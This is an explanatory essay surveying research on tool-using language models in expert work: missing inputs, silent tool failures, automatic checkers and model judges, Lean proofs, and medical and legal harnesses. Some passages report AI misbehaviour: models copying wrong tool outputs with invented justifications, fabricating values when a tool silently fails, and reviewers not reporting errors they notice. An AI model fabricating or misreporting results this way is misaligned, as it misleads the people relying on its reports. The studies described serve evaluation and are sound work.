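Sometimes the note doesn't state the input. It may only imply it through a diagnosis or a medication, as *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) points out, or nobody may have recorded it. Vera Zúñiga, an emergency physician, tested a system that treats unrecorded findings as normal, as that paper's benchmark does. Claude Haiku 4.5 read the notes for 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, and correct code computed six standard scores. The system put 91.2% of patients in the right risk category but 8.5% in one that was too low. A version that asked a simulated clinician for the missing facts put 99.4% in the right category.

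The code in the better version checked whether a missing fact could change the result. The HEART score for chest pain counts 0 to 3 points as low risk and 4 to 6 as moderate. If a patient has 2 points and the result of a blood test worth 0 to 2 points is missing, the total could be anything from 2 to 4, so the system asks for the test. If the patient has 0 points, the total can't exceed 2, so the system doesn't need to ask. Real notes often have such gaps, and only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough information to settle the category.

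### Vague requests and missing tools

*Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can recognize on their own that information or a tool is missing. Its benchmark, FAIL-TaLMs, has 906 working tools and 575 requests that the tools can fulfill. The researchers also made 599 vague versions by deleting a necessary detail, such as the city from a question about the weather, and 575 versions in which a necessary tool was unavailable. Before each model attempted a task, they asked it whether it had enough information, or the right tools. An answer of "no" or "I don't know" counted as noticing the problem.

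| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that a request was vague | 42% | 18% |
| Completed the vague requests | 31% | 36% |
| Noticed that a tool was missing | 70% | 6% |
| Completed tasks with a missing tool | 25% | 28% |
| Completed the original requests | 67% | 68% |

GPT-4o detected far fewer problems but completed slightly more tasks. It succeeded on 36% of vague requests, and in most of those cases (33% of all vague requests) it had first stated that nothing was missing. Some of these successes may be guesses that the grader accepted, since the grader was also GPT-4o and judged whether an answer resolved the request. For example, the weather in a randomly chosen city can look like a good answer to "What is the weather?"

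When models could ask a person for help, they did so on 21% to 61% of the vague requests and completed more of them. Human help made little difference when a tool was missing, even if a person could easily do what the tool did.

Newer models are much better at asking for missing information. In Vera Zúñiga's test, a Claude Opus 5.5 agent that could question a simulated clinician reached 99.6% accuracy with about one question per case, and fewer than a tenth of its questions were irrelevant. It did worse when the clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or didn't know, and in 2.7% of those cases it chose a category before it had enough facts to determine one. The agent had a list of every input the score needs. A model has no such list for a firm's unwritten accounting rules, so this result doesn't show that the agent would have asked about the eight years.

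### Wrong results without an error message

Even a complete and correct request can return a wrong result. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, set out sufficient conditions for an acceptable tool output:

$$d(i,i^*)<\epsilon_i \;\wedge\; d(c,c^*)<\epsilon_c \;\wedge\; d(t,t^*)<\epsilon_t.$$

Here i is the input, c is the context, t is the tool, and a star marks the ideal version of each. Each distance d must stay within a tolerance ε, and ∧ means "and". The wrong weight in the kidney example breaks the first condition, and a faulty tool breaks the third. A faulty tool often gives no error message, which is why researchers call such errors silent.

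One study gave five models of the time a broken calculator. On 300 simple arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), the calculator returned answers with a changed digit, the wrong magnitude or the wrong sign. The models often copied the wrong answer and made up a justification for it, and accuracy fell as much as 47 points below what a model scored without a calculator. Warning the models that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4 improved only from 86% to 89% because it had already caught most of the errors.

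Later studies tested agents partway through a task rather than on single sums, and found the same problem. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *When Tools Fail* that agents' recovery rate dropped by around 37% when the tool's errors were silent. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) provides the best measurement of whether agents notice tool errors. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares, with one faulty tool call per run. In some runs the fault was obvious, such as a timeout. In others the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

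Agents treated the obvious faults as a problem in 91.3% of runs and the wrong values in 58.8%. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which the call had worked. If they would have raised these false alarms at the same rate in the runs with wrong values, the share of wrong values they really caught is

$$\frac{0.588-0.268}{1-0.268}\approx 0.44.$$

After the same correction, the detection rate for obvious faults is about 88%. Kraishan judged detection from what the agents wrote, so errors they noticed but didn't mention counted as missed. The true rates may therefore be somewhat higher.

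The wrong values hardly changed what the agents did. About 60% of runs with wrong values ended with the same bookings, files and balances as a normal run of the same model, while two normal runs matched 63% of the time. In these tasks a wrong value mostly affected what the agent reported, which is still a problem when the report is the product, as it is for most analysts.

More reasoning didn't make the agents better at detecting faults or recovering from them. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models detected faults 9.3 points less often, changed their next step 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally well. The difference in detection was clear only in the Qwen pair, so it may not hold for reasoning models in general. Yin et al. (2026) found that reinforcement learning for stronger reasoning increased tool hallucination,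 the tendency to choose or use tools wrongly, and that attempts to reduce it made the models less useful.

Kraishan also told two Claude models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. This had no measurable effect, unlike the warning in the broken-calculator test. One difference is that the older models in that test only had to judge a single result, while these agents also had a plan to follow.

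A similar instruction works very well when the failure is visible in the result. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as a bank balance with a tool that always returned something unusable. When the tool reported an error, the model never gave a dishonest answer. When the tool reported success but had replaced the value with a redaction mark, 45.3% of answers were dishonest, usually because the model presented the useless result as the answer or invented a value. Across all kinds of failure, 14.1% of answers were dishonest. That rate fell to 0.9% when the team added one sentence requiring the model to write whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED before answering.

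That sentence gives the model a simple way to report a failure it can see. It wouldn't help with an error the model can't see, such as a balance of $4,182 that should have been $5,182. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, describes how tools can also return something true but leave out a qualification. If a tool omits that a finding comes from mice, the agent may write a fluent but wrong sentence about people. Programs that compare a result with a second record can catch some of these errors.

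Telling models to trust their tools less isn't a general solution. *ToolFailBench* penalizes a model for replacing the tool's share price with one it remembers, while the broken-calculator test penalizes it for accepting the calculator's wrong product. To pass both, a model must recognize that a share price may have changed since its training but the value of 15 × 58 hasn't. People in most professions regularly make this distinction, which requires knowledge of the field that no tool supplies.

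### Better answers with weaker reasoning

Tools can change how a model reasons even when every call works. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) studied this in *From Proof to Program*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. They assembled 1,679 competition math problems for which Python code helps but can't provide the whole solution, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without a code interpreter.

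One of their examples asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a script that tried many starting numbers and found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6. It took the search as strong evidence that there were no others. The answer is right, but a search up to some limit can't rule out larger numbers. A short argument can. If the set starts at n, two of the products add up to at least

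$$n(n+3)+(n+1)(n+2),$$

and the third is at most (n+4)(n+5). The first expression is larger whenever n is above 6, so there is nothing left to find.

To measure such shortcuts, the team assessed solutions with correct final answers on three measures besides accuracy. GPT-5 compared each model's solutions with and without code, in random order, and picked the one with fewer errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic. GPT-5 also counted how many steps of a reference solution each solution omitted. A small model trained on about 800,000 labeled steps scored the soundness of each step.

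| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Comparisons won by the solution with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |

The paper's summary reports that tools raised accuracy by up to 19.3 points, but that solutions without tools won comparisons up to 41.5% more often. These figures come from different models, and the two models that gained the most accuracy from code didn't lose the comparisons when they used it. The 19.3-point gain is o4-mini's, and its solutions with code won slightly more than half of the comparisons. Claude Opus 4 had the second-largest gain, and its solutions with code clearly won when GPT-5 judged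 them. The 41.5% comes from GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell slightly with code and whose solutions without code won 58.6% of comparisons, against 41.4% for those with code.

On average, though, solutions without code won 52.4% of the comparisons. They were missing 46.2% of the reference steps, while solutions with code were missing 48.8%. A valid solution that takes a different route from the reference also counts as missing steps. With code, models made fewer arithmetic errors but more errors of logic, assumption and strategy. The gap between solutions with and without code also widened as models made more calls, but harder problems probably need more calls, so this doesn't prove that the calls weaken the reasoning. Two of the researchers read 10 suspicious solutions from each model and found that just over half used computation in place of an argument.

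Whether a client needs the argument behind an answer depends on the question. A bookkeeper who needs only a figure, such as $5,400, can use one that a program found. Someone who asks whether a pricing rule can ever produce a loss needs the argument, because a simulation that found no losses may have missed one that will occur.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. Telling the model to treat code results only as hints improved the reasoning in its solutions but lowered accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. They also fine-tuned the model on pairs of solutions to prefer the one in which code supported the reasoning. The fine-tuned model's solutions won 58.2% of comparisons with those of the original model using code, and accuracy rose slightly to 27.6%. The training evidently changed how the model used the tool much more than how many problems it could solve.

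## Can automatic checkers catch the errors that remain?

Nothing in an ordinary tool call stops a model from misusing a correct result. A checker comes later, once the model has produced an output, and the harness can refuse to deliver anything that fails it. The loop runs like this:

1. The model proposes an output, such as a proof or a depreciation schedule.
2. The harness runs the checker on it.
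3. If the output passes, the harness delivers it.
4. If it fails, the harness sends the reason back and the model tries again, up to a limit of n attempts.

If the checker never makes a mistake, the system delivers a correct result whenever at least one attempt succeeds. That probability is pass@n, or 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for independent attempts that each succeed with probability p. A model that is right half the time produces at least one correct result in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. In the other 0.1% of cases the system delivers nothing, and a person can take over. The system never delivers a wrong result, so the number of attempts affects only how often it delivers anything. The check has to be exact, and it has to be inexpensive to run because the harness runs it on every attempt.

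Retries don't help with tasks the model never gets right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyzed published attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, at 128 math problems. The average success rate was 27%. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

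### What happens when the checker makes mistakes

Most checkers sometimes accept bad work and reject good work. Let t be the probability that the checker accepts a correct output, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability a, and accepted at all with probability s:

$$a = t\,p, \qquad s = t\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Attempt k delivers a correct result if the checker rejected the k − 1 attempts before it and attempt k is both correct and accepted. Adding up the n possibilities gives

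$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-s)^{k-1}a = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right).$$

As the firm pays for more attempts (n), this approaches a/s but never exceeds it. With p = 0.5, t = 0.95 and f = 0.2, the limit is about 83%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, described this limit for programs that have to pass tests. They found that the best number of attempts was often below ten when wrong answers were penalized.

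*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) also shows that an answer which passes only after many failures is more likely to be a false pass. Suppose half of a firm's tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct output at each attempt, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The checker accepts all correct outputs and a tenth of the wrong ones. Of the outputs that pass at the first attempt, 90% are correct. That share falls to 60% at the second attempt and 39% at the third, because by then nearly all the remaining tasks are hard. A sensible harness would therefore send late passes to a person for review.

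The false-acceptance rate f depends on the model as well as the checker. Iyengar looked at 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems whose original tests accept some wrong programs. Those tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but they are presumably closer to correct. A firm that switches to a better model therefore has to measure f again.

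A checker can lower the success rate if rejected work isn't retried. An agent given one attempt at each problem in a set of real software problems fixed 32.5% of them. When a model screened the fixes and nobody replaced the rejected ones, the figure fell to 25.1%. The loss matters less if a person redoes the rejected work, as the bookkeeper could.

### Formal proof as the clearest success

In mathematics, Lean comes very close to the ideal checker. It is a programming language in which people can write definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math used it on the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens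 of AI agents, which rewrote the proof as about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, a project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports 2.05 million declarations (the separate definitions and statements that make up the code). If agents working without a checker had an independent 99.99% chance of getting each one right, the chance of no errors would be about 1 in 10⁸⁹. Lean keeps errors from accumulating because it rejects a faulty step at once, and an agent has to replace it. The work also revealed 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that the team had to resolve, so the agents and the checker together were more thorough than decades of human refereeing.

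This is the best evidence that an added module can let unreliable models do reliable expert work. But mathematics is unusually well suited to automatic checking, because a theorem's statement defines exactly what must be proved and a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

Lean can't establish that the formal statement is the one somebody meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, though it would reject any proof of it.

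A formal statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous than a false one, because the checker accepts its proof. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume so. One paper settles an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries.

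Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The statement of the classification rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The author considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the list were missing a group, for example, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. People who want to reuse parts of a proof have more to read. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that the final statement of Anthropic's proof is right, but that some intermediate results are narrower than those in the papers they follow.

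### Company rules that a solver enforces

In most professions, the counterpart of the formal statement is a policy or brief in ordinary language. In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) translated an airline's policy into logic that a program called Z3 could enforce. Z3 is a solver that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. They used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. These tasks come with 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy on cancellations, rebookings and compensation.

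When the agent tries to cancel a booking, the harness holds the call. A language model reads the conversation and fills in the facts the rules depend on, such as when the customer booked. Z3 then tests whether the facts, the rules and the call are compatible. If they aren't, the harness blocks the call and returns the conflicting conditions to the agent, which can revise its plan up to three times.

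GPT-4.1 ran each of the 50 tasks four times. Its write calls, which change a record, were invalid about half the time without the solver and 29% of the time with it. The agent also made slightly fewer of the correct calls with the solver, so its overall success rate rose only a little. But it became more consistent. Between pass^1 (success on a single run) and pass^4 (success on all four), the success rate fell by 26% with the solver, compared with 40% without it.

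Some of the remaining invalid calls probably occur because the language model that fills in the facts gets one wrong, such as a booking time, and Z3 can't detect the error. A call can also comply with every rule and still be the wrong one, for example if it makes a permitted flight change that the customer didn't ask for.

Translating the policy was harder than enforcing it. Fully automatic attempts produced code that didn't run or left out essential rules. A commercial tool did better, and a language model rated its version about 95% complete. But that version rendered one rule as

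$$\text{booked within 24 hours} \Rightarrow \text{may cancel}.$$

A human reader understands that later cancellations need some other justification. The formula doesn't forbid them, and Z3 allows any call that is compatible with the formulas, so it allows anything the formulas leave out. The researchers had to review and repair the translation by hand. Because a policy changes much less often than an agent acts on it, that work may still be worth the effort for rules about refunds or payments.

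### How often model judges accept flawed work

No formula defines a sound diagnosis or a clear memo, so developers often have a second model, called a model judge, grade such work, usually against a rubric. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six open models as judges of agents that work with electronic health records. Ghafouri made 416 copies of 193 correct runs and planted one error in each copy. A conventional program with access to the full records also checked each run against fixed rules.

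| Planted error | Cases | Caught by rule checker | Caught by average judge | Caught by majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Lab result ignored | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
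| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

Rules and judges miss different errors, so together they caught 97% of the errors, which is a strong argument for using both. However, Ghafouri had kept only the correct runs that the rule checker passed, so the test couldn't measure how often the checker would reject good work. The tasks were also short, and real runs can contain several errors.

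The judges' verdicts depended heavily on what information they were given. When given only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged. When given the agent's actions and the actual records, they flagged about 7% of the correct runs.

Misreported values are the most worrying type of error for anyone who relies on a report. The average judge caught half of them, and a majority vote caught fewer because voting reinforces mistakes that most judges share. In nine of 40 verdicts that passed a run as safe, the judge's explanation included the fact that the reported value contradicted the record.

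Automatic checkers often share mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a randomly chosen judge accepted 51% of the wrong answers to a set of math problems, and a majority vote of nine such verdicts accepted 53%. Voting helped on graduate-level science questions, by up to 4.8 points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 cases that a specialized grading model had confidently gotten wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected by chance.

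LLM judges are particularly bad at noticing omissions, because a missing fact, such as an allergy, leaves no sentence to check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI systems that draft a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. They had eight judge designs score complete, accurate notes and copies with one error. When the error was an added or altered statement, the judges scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

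Rewording the prompt and taking more votes barely helped. Having the model first list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note helped more. The more sensitive of two such methods caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission, so it still missed almost two thirds of them, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. The best of the eight original designs caught 8.3% of the incomplete notes at about the same rate of false alarms. Part of the gain came from letting the model reason at length, which the original designs didn't allow.

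Automatic judges do much better when they are given the right answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared answers to legal questions with the official ones. It accepted about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the correct ones. This mainly shows that judges can compare texts, because a new piece of legal work has no official answer to compare against.

An imperfect judge can still save a lot of checking. In the earlier example, 20 of the 400 depreciation schedules are wrong. If a judge catches 90% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 6% of the correct ones, the bookkeeper reviews about 41 schedules instead of 400, and two errors remain among the other 359. If the judge catches only half of the errors, as with the misreported values, ten remain. Two remaining errors may be tolerable in depreciation schedules, which a later audit could correct, but not in drug doses.

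### Reviewing one's own work

A model that reviews its own output is at a further disadvantage because its context contains the reasoning that led to the error. Ghafouri's judges were 18 points worse at telling misreported values from correct ones when they could read the agent's reasoning. She found no sign that judges favored agents from their own model family, once she allowed for the type of error. So a new session of the same model, given the records but not the reasoning, may review the work better than the session that produced it.

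Reviewers can also avoid an error without reporting it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models played a judge and were given the correct record and a lawyer's argument containing a planted error. The error reached only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, although some models may have remembered the real case instead of checking the record. The models openly corrected the lawyer in 9% of rulings, and in 25% when the prompt stated their duty to check. Claude Opus 5 corrected the lawyer much more often, at 53% and 84%. If the reviewer says nothing, the faulty argument stays in the file for the next reader.

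Human reviewers also miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Unlike the model judges, they caught omissions about as often as other errors. Experts also sometimes disagree about what a good result is. When experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts preferred the same report 58% of the time, while an expert and a GPT-5.5 judge agreed 68% of the time. These figures are rough because they come from ten pairs and 50 judgments, but no checker can be exact where experts apply different standards.

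### Which parts of expert work can be specified

A requirement can have a reliable check if an expert can say, before seeing the work, what evidence would settle whether it is met. Much of professional work includes requirements of this kind:

| Requirement | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The totals agree with the ledger | Arithmetic | A wrong entry in the ledger |
| Every cited clause is still in force | A lookup in a register of amendments | Amendments missing from the register |
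| A lab test comes before the drug order | A rule applied to the agent's actions | A test that doesn't suit the patient |
| The note contains every fact from the consultation | A list of facts, each looked up in the note | Facts missing from the list |
| The conclusion follows from the evidence | An expert's judgment, perhaps with a model judge | Errors that the reviewers share |

The clause example comes from *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), in which a simple lookup flags exactly the clauses that the register marks as replaced. The paper also studies reviews with a quarter or half of the register's links deleted. Firms with gaps in their records could face a similar problem.

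The last row covers the work that professionals charge most for. Rubrics break part of this work into smaller questions. The benchmark *DAYJOB* (2026) also lets its judge open files and inspect the work, which should help with faults like the misshapen bathroom model. But an expert has to write a rubric for each new task. *BRIDGE* (2026), which used a model judge for GDPval's office tasks, describes that judge as at best a proxy for what experts prefer.

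The depreciation schedule needs several kinds of checks. A check that only compares the total with the purchase price would pass the wrong version, because five charges of $9,600 add up to $48,000. A check for the firm's own rule would reject it, but a program that contains the rule could also calculate the $5,400 itself. If the firm plans to scrap the machine in three years, the eight-year schedule would pass this check and still be wrong.

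## How much do specialised systems add in medicine, law and finance?

Companies now combine tools, retrieval and checks into systems built for a single profession, and they usually announce how the finished system did against human professionals. A buyer may want to know that, but it doesn't reveal what the added parts contribute, because the model inside might do nearly as well without them. Let S(M, H) be the score of model M in harness H. The gain from a specialised harness is

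$$S(M, H_{\text{special}}) - S(M, H_{\text{plain}}),$$

and the gain from a newer model is

$$S(M_{\text{new}}, H) - S(M_{\text{old}}, H).$$

Medicine and finance have measurements of both kinds. In law, the best-known tests compare one finished product with another.

### A panel of doctors played by one model

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a harness for diagnosis, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. One language model plays five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser proposes up to three tests that would best tell those diseases apart, and Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the current favorite. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would give the same information. Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test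 names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent. A case goes like this:

1. The panel reads a short description of the patient, typically two or three sentences.
2. The five roles debate and agree to ask questions, order tests or, if they are certain enough, give a diagnosis.
3. In one version, a separate model call estimates what the tests would cost, and the panel can cancel some of them.
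4. The panel reads the answers or test results and starts another round.

The roles are instructions to the same model, and none of them comes with a medical database. Any gain must therefore come from better use of the model's existing knowledge and the information it requests.

The team tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which it turned into simulated consultations. A second language model, the gatekeeper, had the full case file and revealed a finding only if the panel requested it. If the panel ordered a test that the real doctors had never done, the gatekeeper generated a result that fitted the case, because "not available" would have hinted that the panel was on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found eight potentially problematic, none of which gave away the diagnosis. A third model graded the final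 diagnosis on a five-point scale, where a four or five meant that the patient's treatment would be largely right.

The journal *Science* published the study in October 2026. 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal's cases. General physicians got 36% with textbooks and internet search, and 22% without them. On more typical cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

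### What the models score without the panel

The 2025 preprint of the study shows how much of this success is due to the model. Its main tests used o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
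| o3 in MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 in several MAI-DxO panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The single panel without a budget beat the physicians by 62 points, and o3 alone beat them by almost 59. The 3.3-point difference between the panel and o3 could be chance. Several panels working in parallel, with another panel choosing the final answer, beat o3 alone by 6.9 points, which is a statistically clear gain. But o3 ran only once per case in this comparison, so part of that gain may come from having several attempts.

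The cost saving is more impressive. With a budget, the panel was about as accurate as o3 alone and spent less than a third as much. Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. o3 alone suspected antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the answer with a targeted test, for a total of $795.

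The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models, with weaker models gaining more. The team compared the panel with a very short prompt that told the model to order tests and ask questions until it could reach a diagnosis. A more careful prompt without the five roles might have produced some of the same improvement, so the panel itself probably adds less than 11 points.

The 2026 results are consistent with this. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the study's own data indicate that much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models, and that Microsoft's system adds a further benefit. The best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *DxO* (Begeek, 2026) adds that the system's gains are limited on emergency cases. The lead of 80% to 47% on those cases presumably comes mostly from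 the model.

The 83% figure is no higher than the preprint's range for o3, even though the later models are stronger. The published study may have used a different configuration or stricter grading, or the written information in the remaining cases may support more than one reasonable diagnosis.

Physicians with references were also much more accurate than those without, at 36% compared with 22%. If the two groups were comparable, books and search added 14 percentage points, more than any version of the panel added to o3's accuracy. A fair test of the finished product would let physicians use whatever they normally use, perhaps including a plain language model.

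### What a simulated patient leaves out

Every patient in the journal's cases has a disease notable enough to publish, so the benchmark can't measure how often the system would diagnose a serious illness in someone who is healthy or has a harmless complaint. Such errors matter a great deal in ordinary practice. Suppose 1,000 people come in with tiredness and ten of them have a rare disease. A system that finds 83% of such cases identifies about eight. If it also wrongly suspects a serious disease in 5% of the other 990, it produces about 50 false alarms, each of which may lead to a biopsy or weeks of worry.

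The simulation accounts for the price of tests but not for their pain, their risk to the patient or the wait for results. The gatekeeper also answers every clear question, whereas a real patient may be confused, embarrassed or unconscious. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) covers a separate study in which an AI model also beat a large group of physicians. The researchers stressed that the model worked from text alone, while clinicians also respond to images, sounds and nonverbal cues.

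The human baseline was weaker than the care such patients would usually get. The physicians were generalists working alone, while a hospital would give cases this hard to specialists or a team. Nori and colleagues ask whether a model with knowledge of every specialty should be compared with one doctor or with a whole hospital.

For these reasons, the 83% score is weak evidence of whether patients would get better. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has begun a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will test the system on real patients in the emergency department and the hospital.

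### Newer models in the same medical harness

Much medical work takes place in databases and imaging software rather than in conversation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *HealthAgentBench* from 75 tasks of this kind, such as finding errors in hospital records, correcting an X-ray report and selecting the tumor areas on a microscope slide. The agent gets real patient data, a computer with analysis software and brief instructions, but no web access. It either passes or fails each task, and tasks often combine several questions so that an agent can't pass by guessing.

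The study holds the harness fixed for each company's models. OpenAI's run in Codex, its coding harness, and Anthropic's in Claude Code:

| Harness | Model | Tasks passed out of 75 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 34.7% |
| Codex | GPT-6 Sol | 31 | 41.3% |
| Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 38 | 50.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 32.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 | 50.7% |
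| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 | 57.3% |

Moving from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 raised the success rate by 25 points, without any new medical tool. Each agent tried each task once, so a single score could easily be off by ten points, but the pattern is the same for both companies.

One group of tasks shows how a new model can make better use of an old harness. Liu and colleagues gave the agents 51 questions about hospital records, once in five smaller batches and once all together. Opus 5.5 answered every question correctly both times. Opus 5 got 48 right in the smaller batches but 27 when given all the questions together. It didn't write code for 24 of the calculations and instead filled in the most common answers from the training examples. Opus 5.5 handed the calculations to four subagents, which are further copies of a model that work on parts of a task, while Opus 5 launched none.

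The improvement varies by task. GPT-6 Astra passed all 11 tasks that required a statistical model to predict medical events or survival. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each passed nine of ten tasks on selecting tumour areas. But no agent passed more than three of ten tasks on CT scans or two of ten on MRI. The agents opened the scans and looked at the right slices, but still disagreed with the reference labels. A specialised image-reading program might help, though Liu and colleagues didn't test one. The way the software presented the images may also have contributed to the failures.

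Opus 5.5 also found all the required errors in only half of the data-quality tasks, where an agent has to search eight tables totalling more than 800,000 rows. These agents already have the tools to run any query, but they lack a complete plan for where to look.

### Real court cases that don't support the claim

Invented court cases are the best-known failure of language models in law. Legal research products try to prevent them with retrieval. The company divides its library of judgments and statutes into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It converts the lawyer's question in the same way. A common measure of how well a question q matches a passage d is

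$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert},$$

which is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The harness places the best matches in the model's context, often after combining this ranking with a keyword search, and tells the model to answer from them and cite them. A lawyer can then click on a citation and read a real judgment.

The formula measures whether a passage is about the right subject, not whether it is binding law. A judgment that a higher court has since overruled may match the question as well as the judgment that overruled it. The best match may also come from a dissenting opinion, a court in another state, or a paragraph where the judge sets out one side's argument before rejecting it. Even with the right passage in its context, the model can overstate it, for example by turning a ruling about commercial leases into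 a rule for all tenants.

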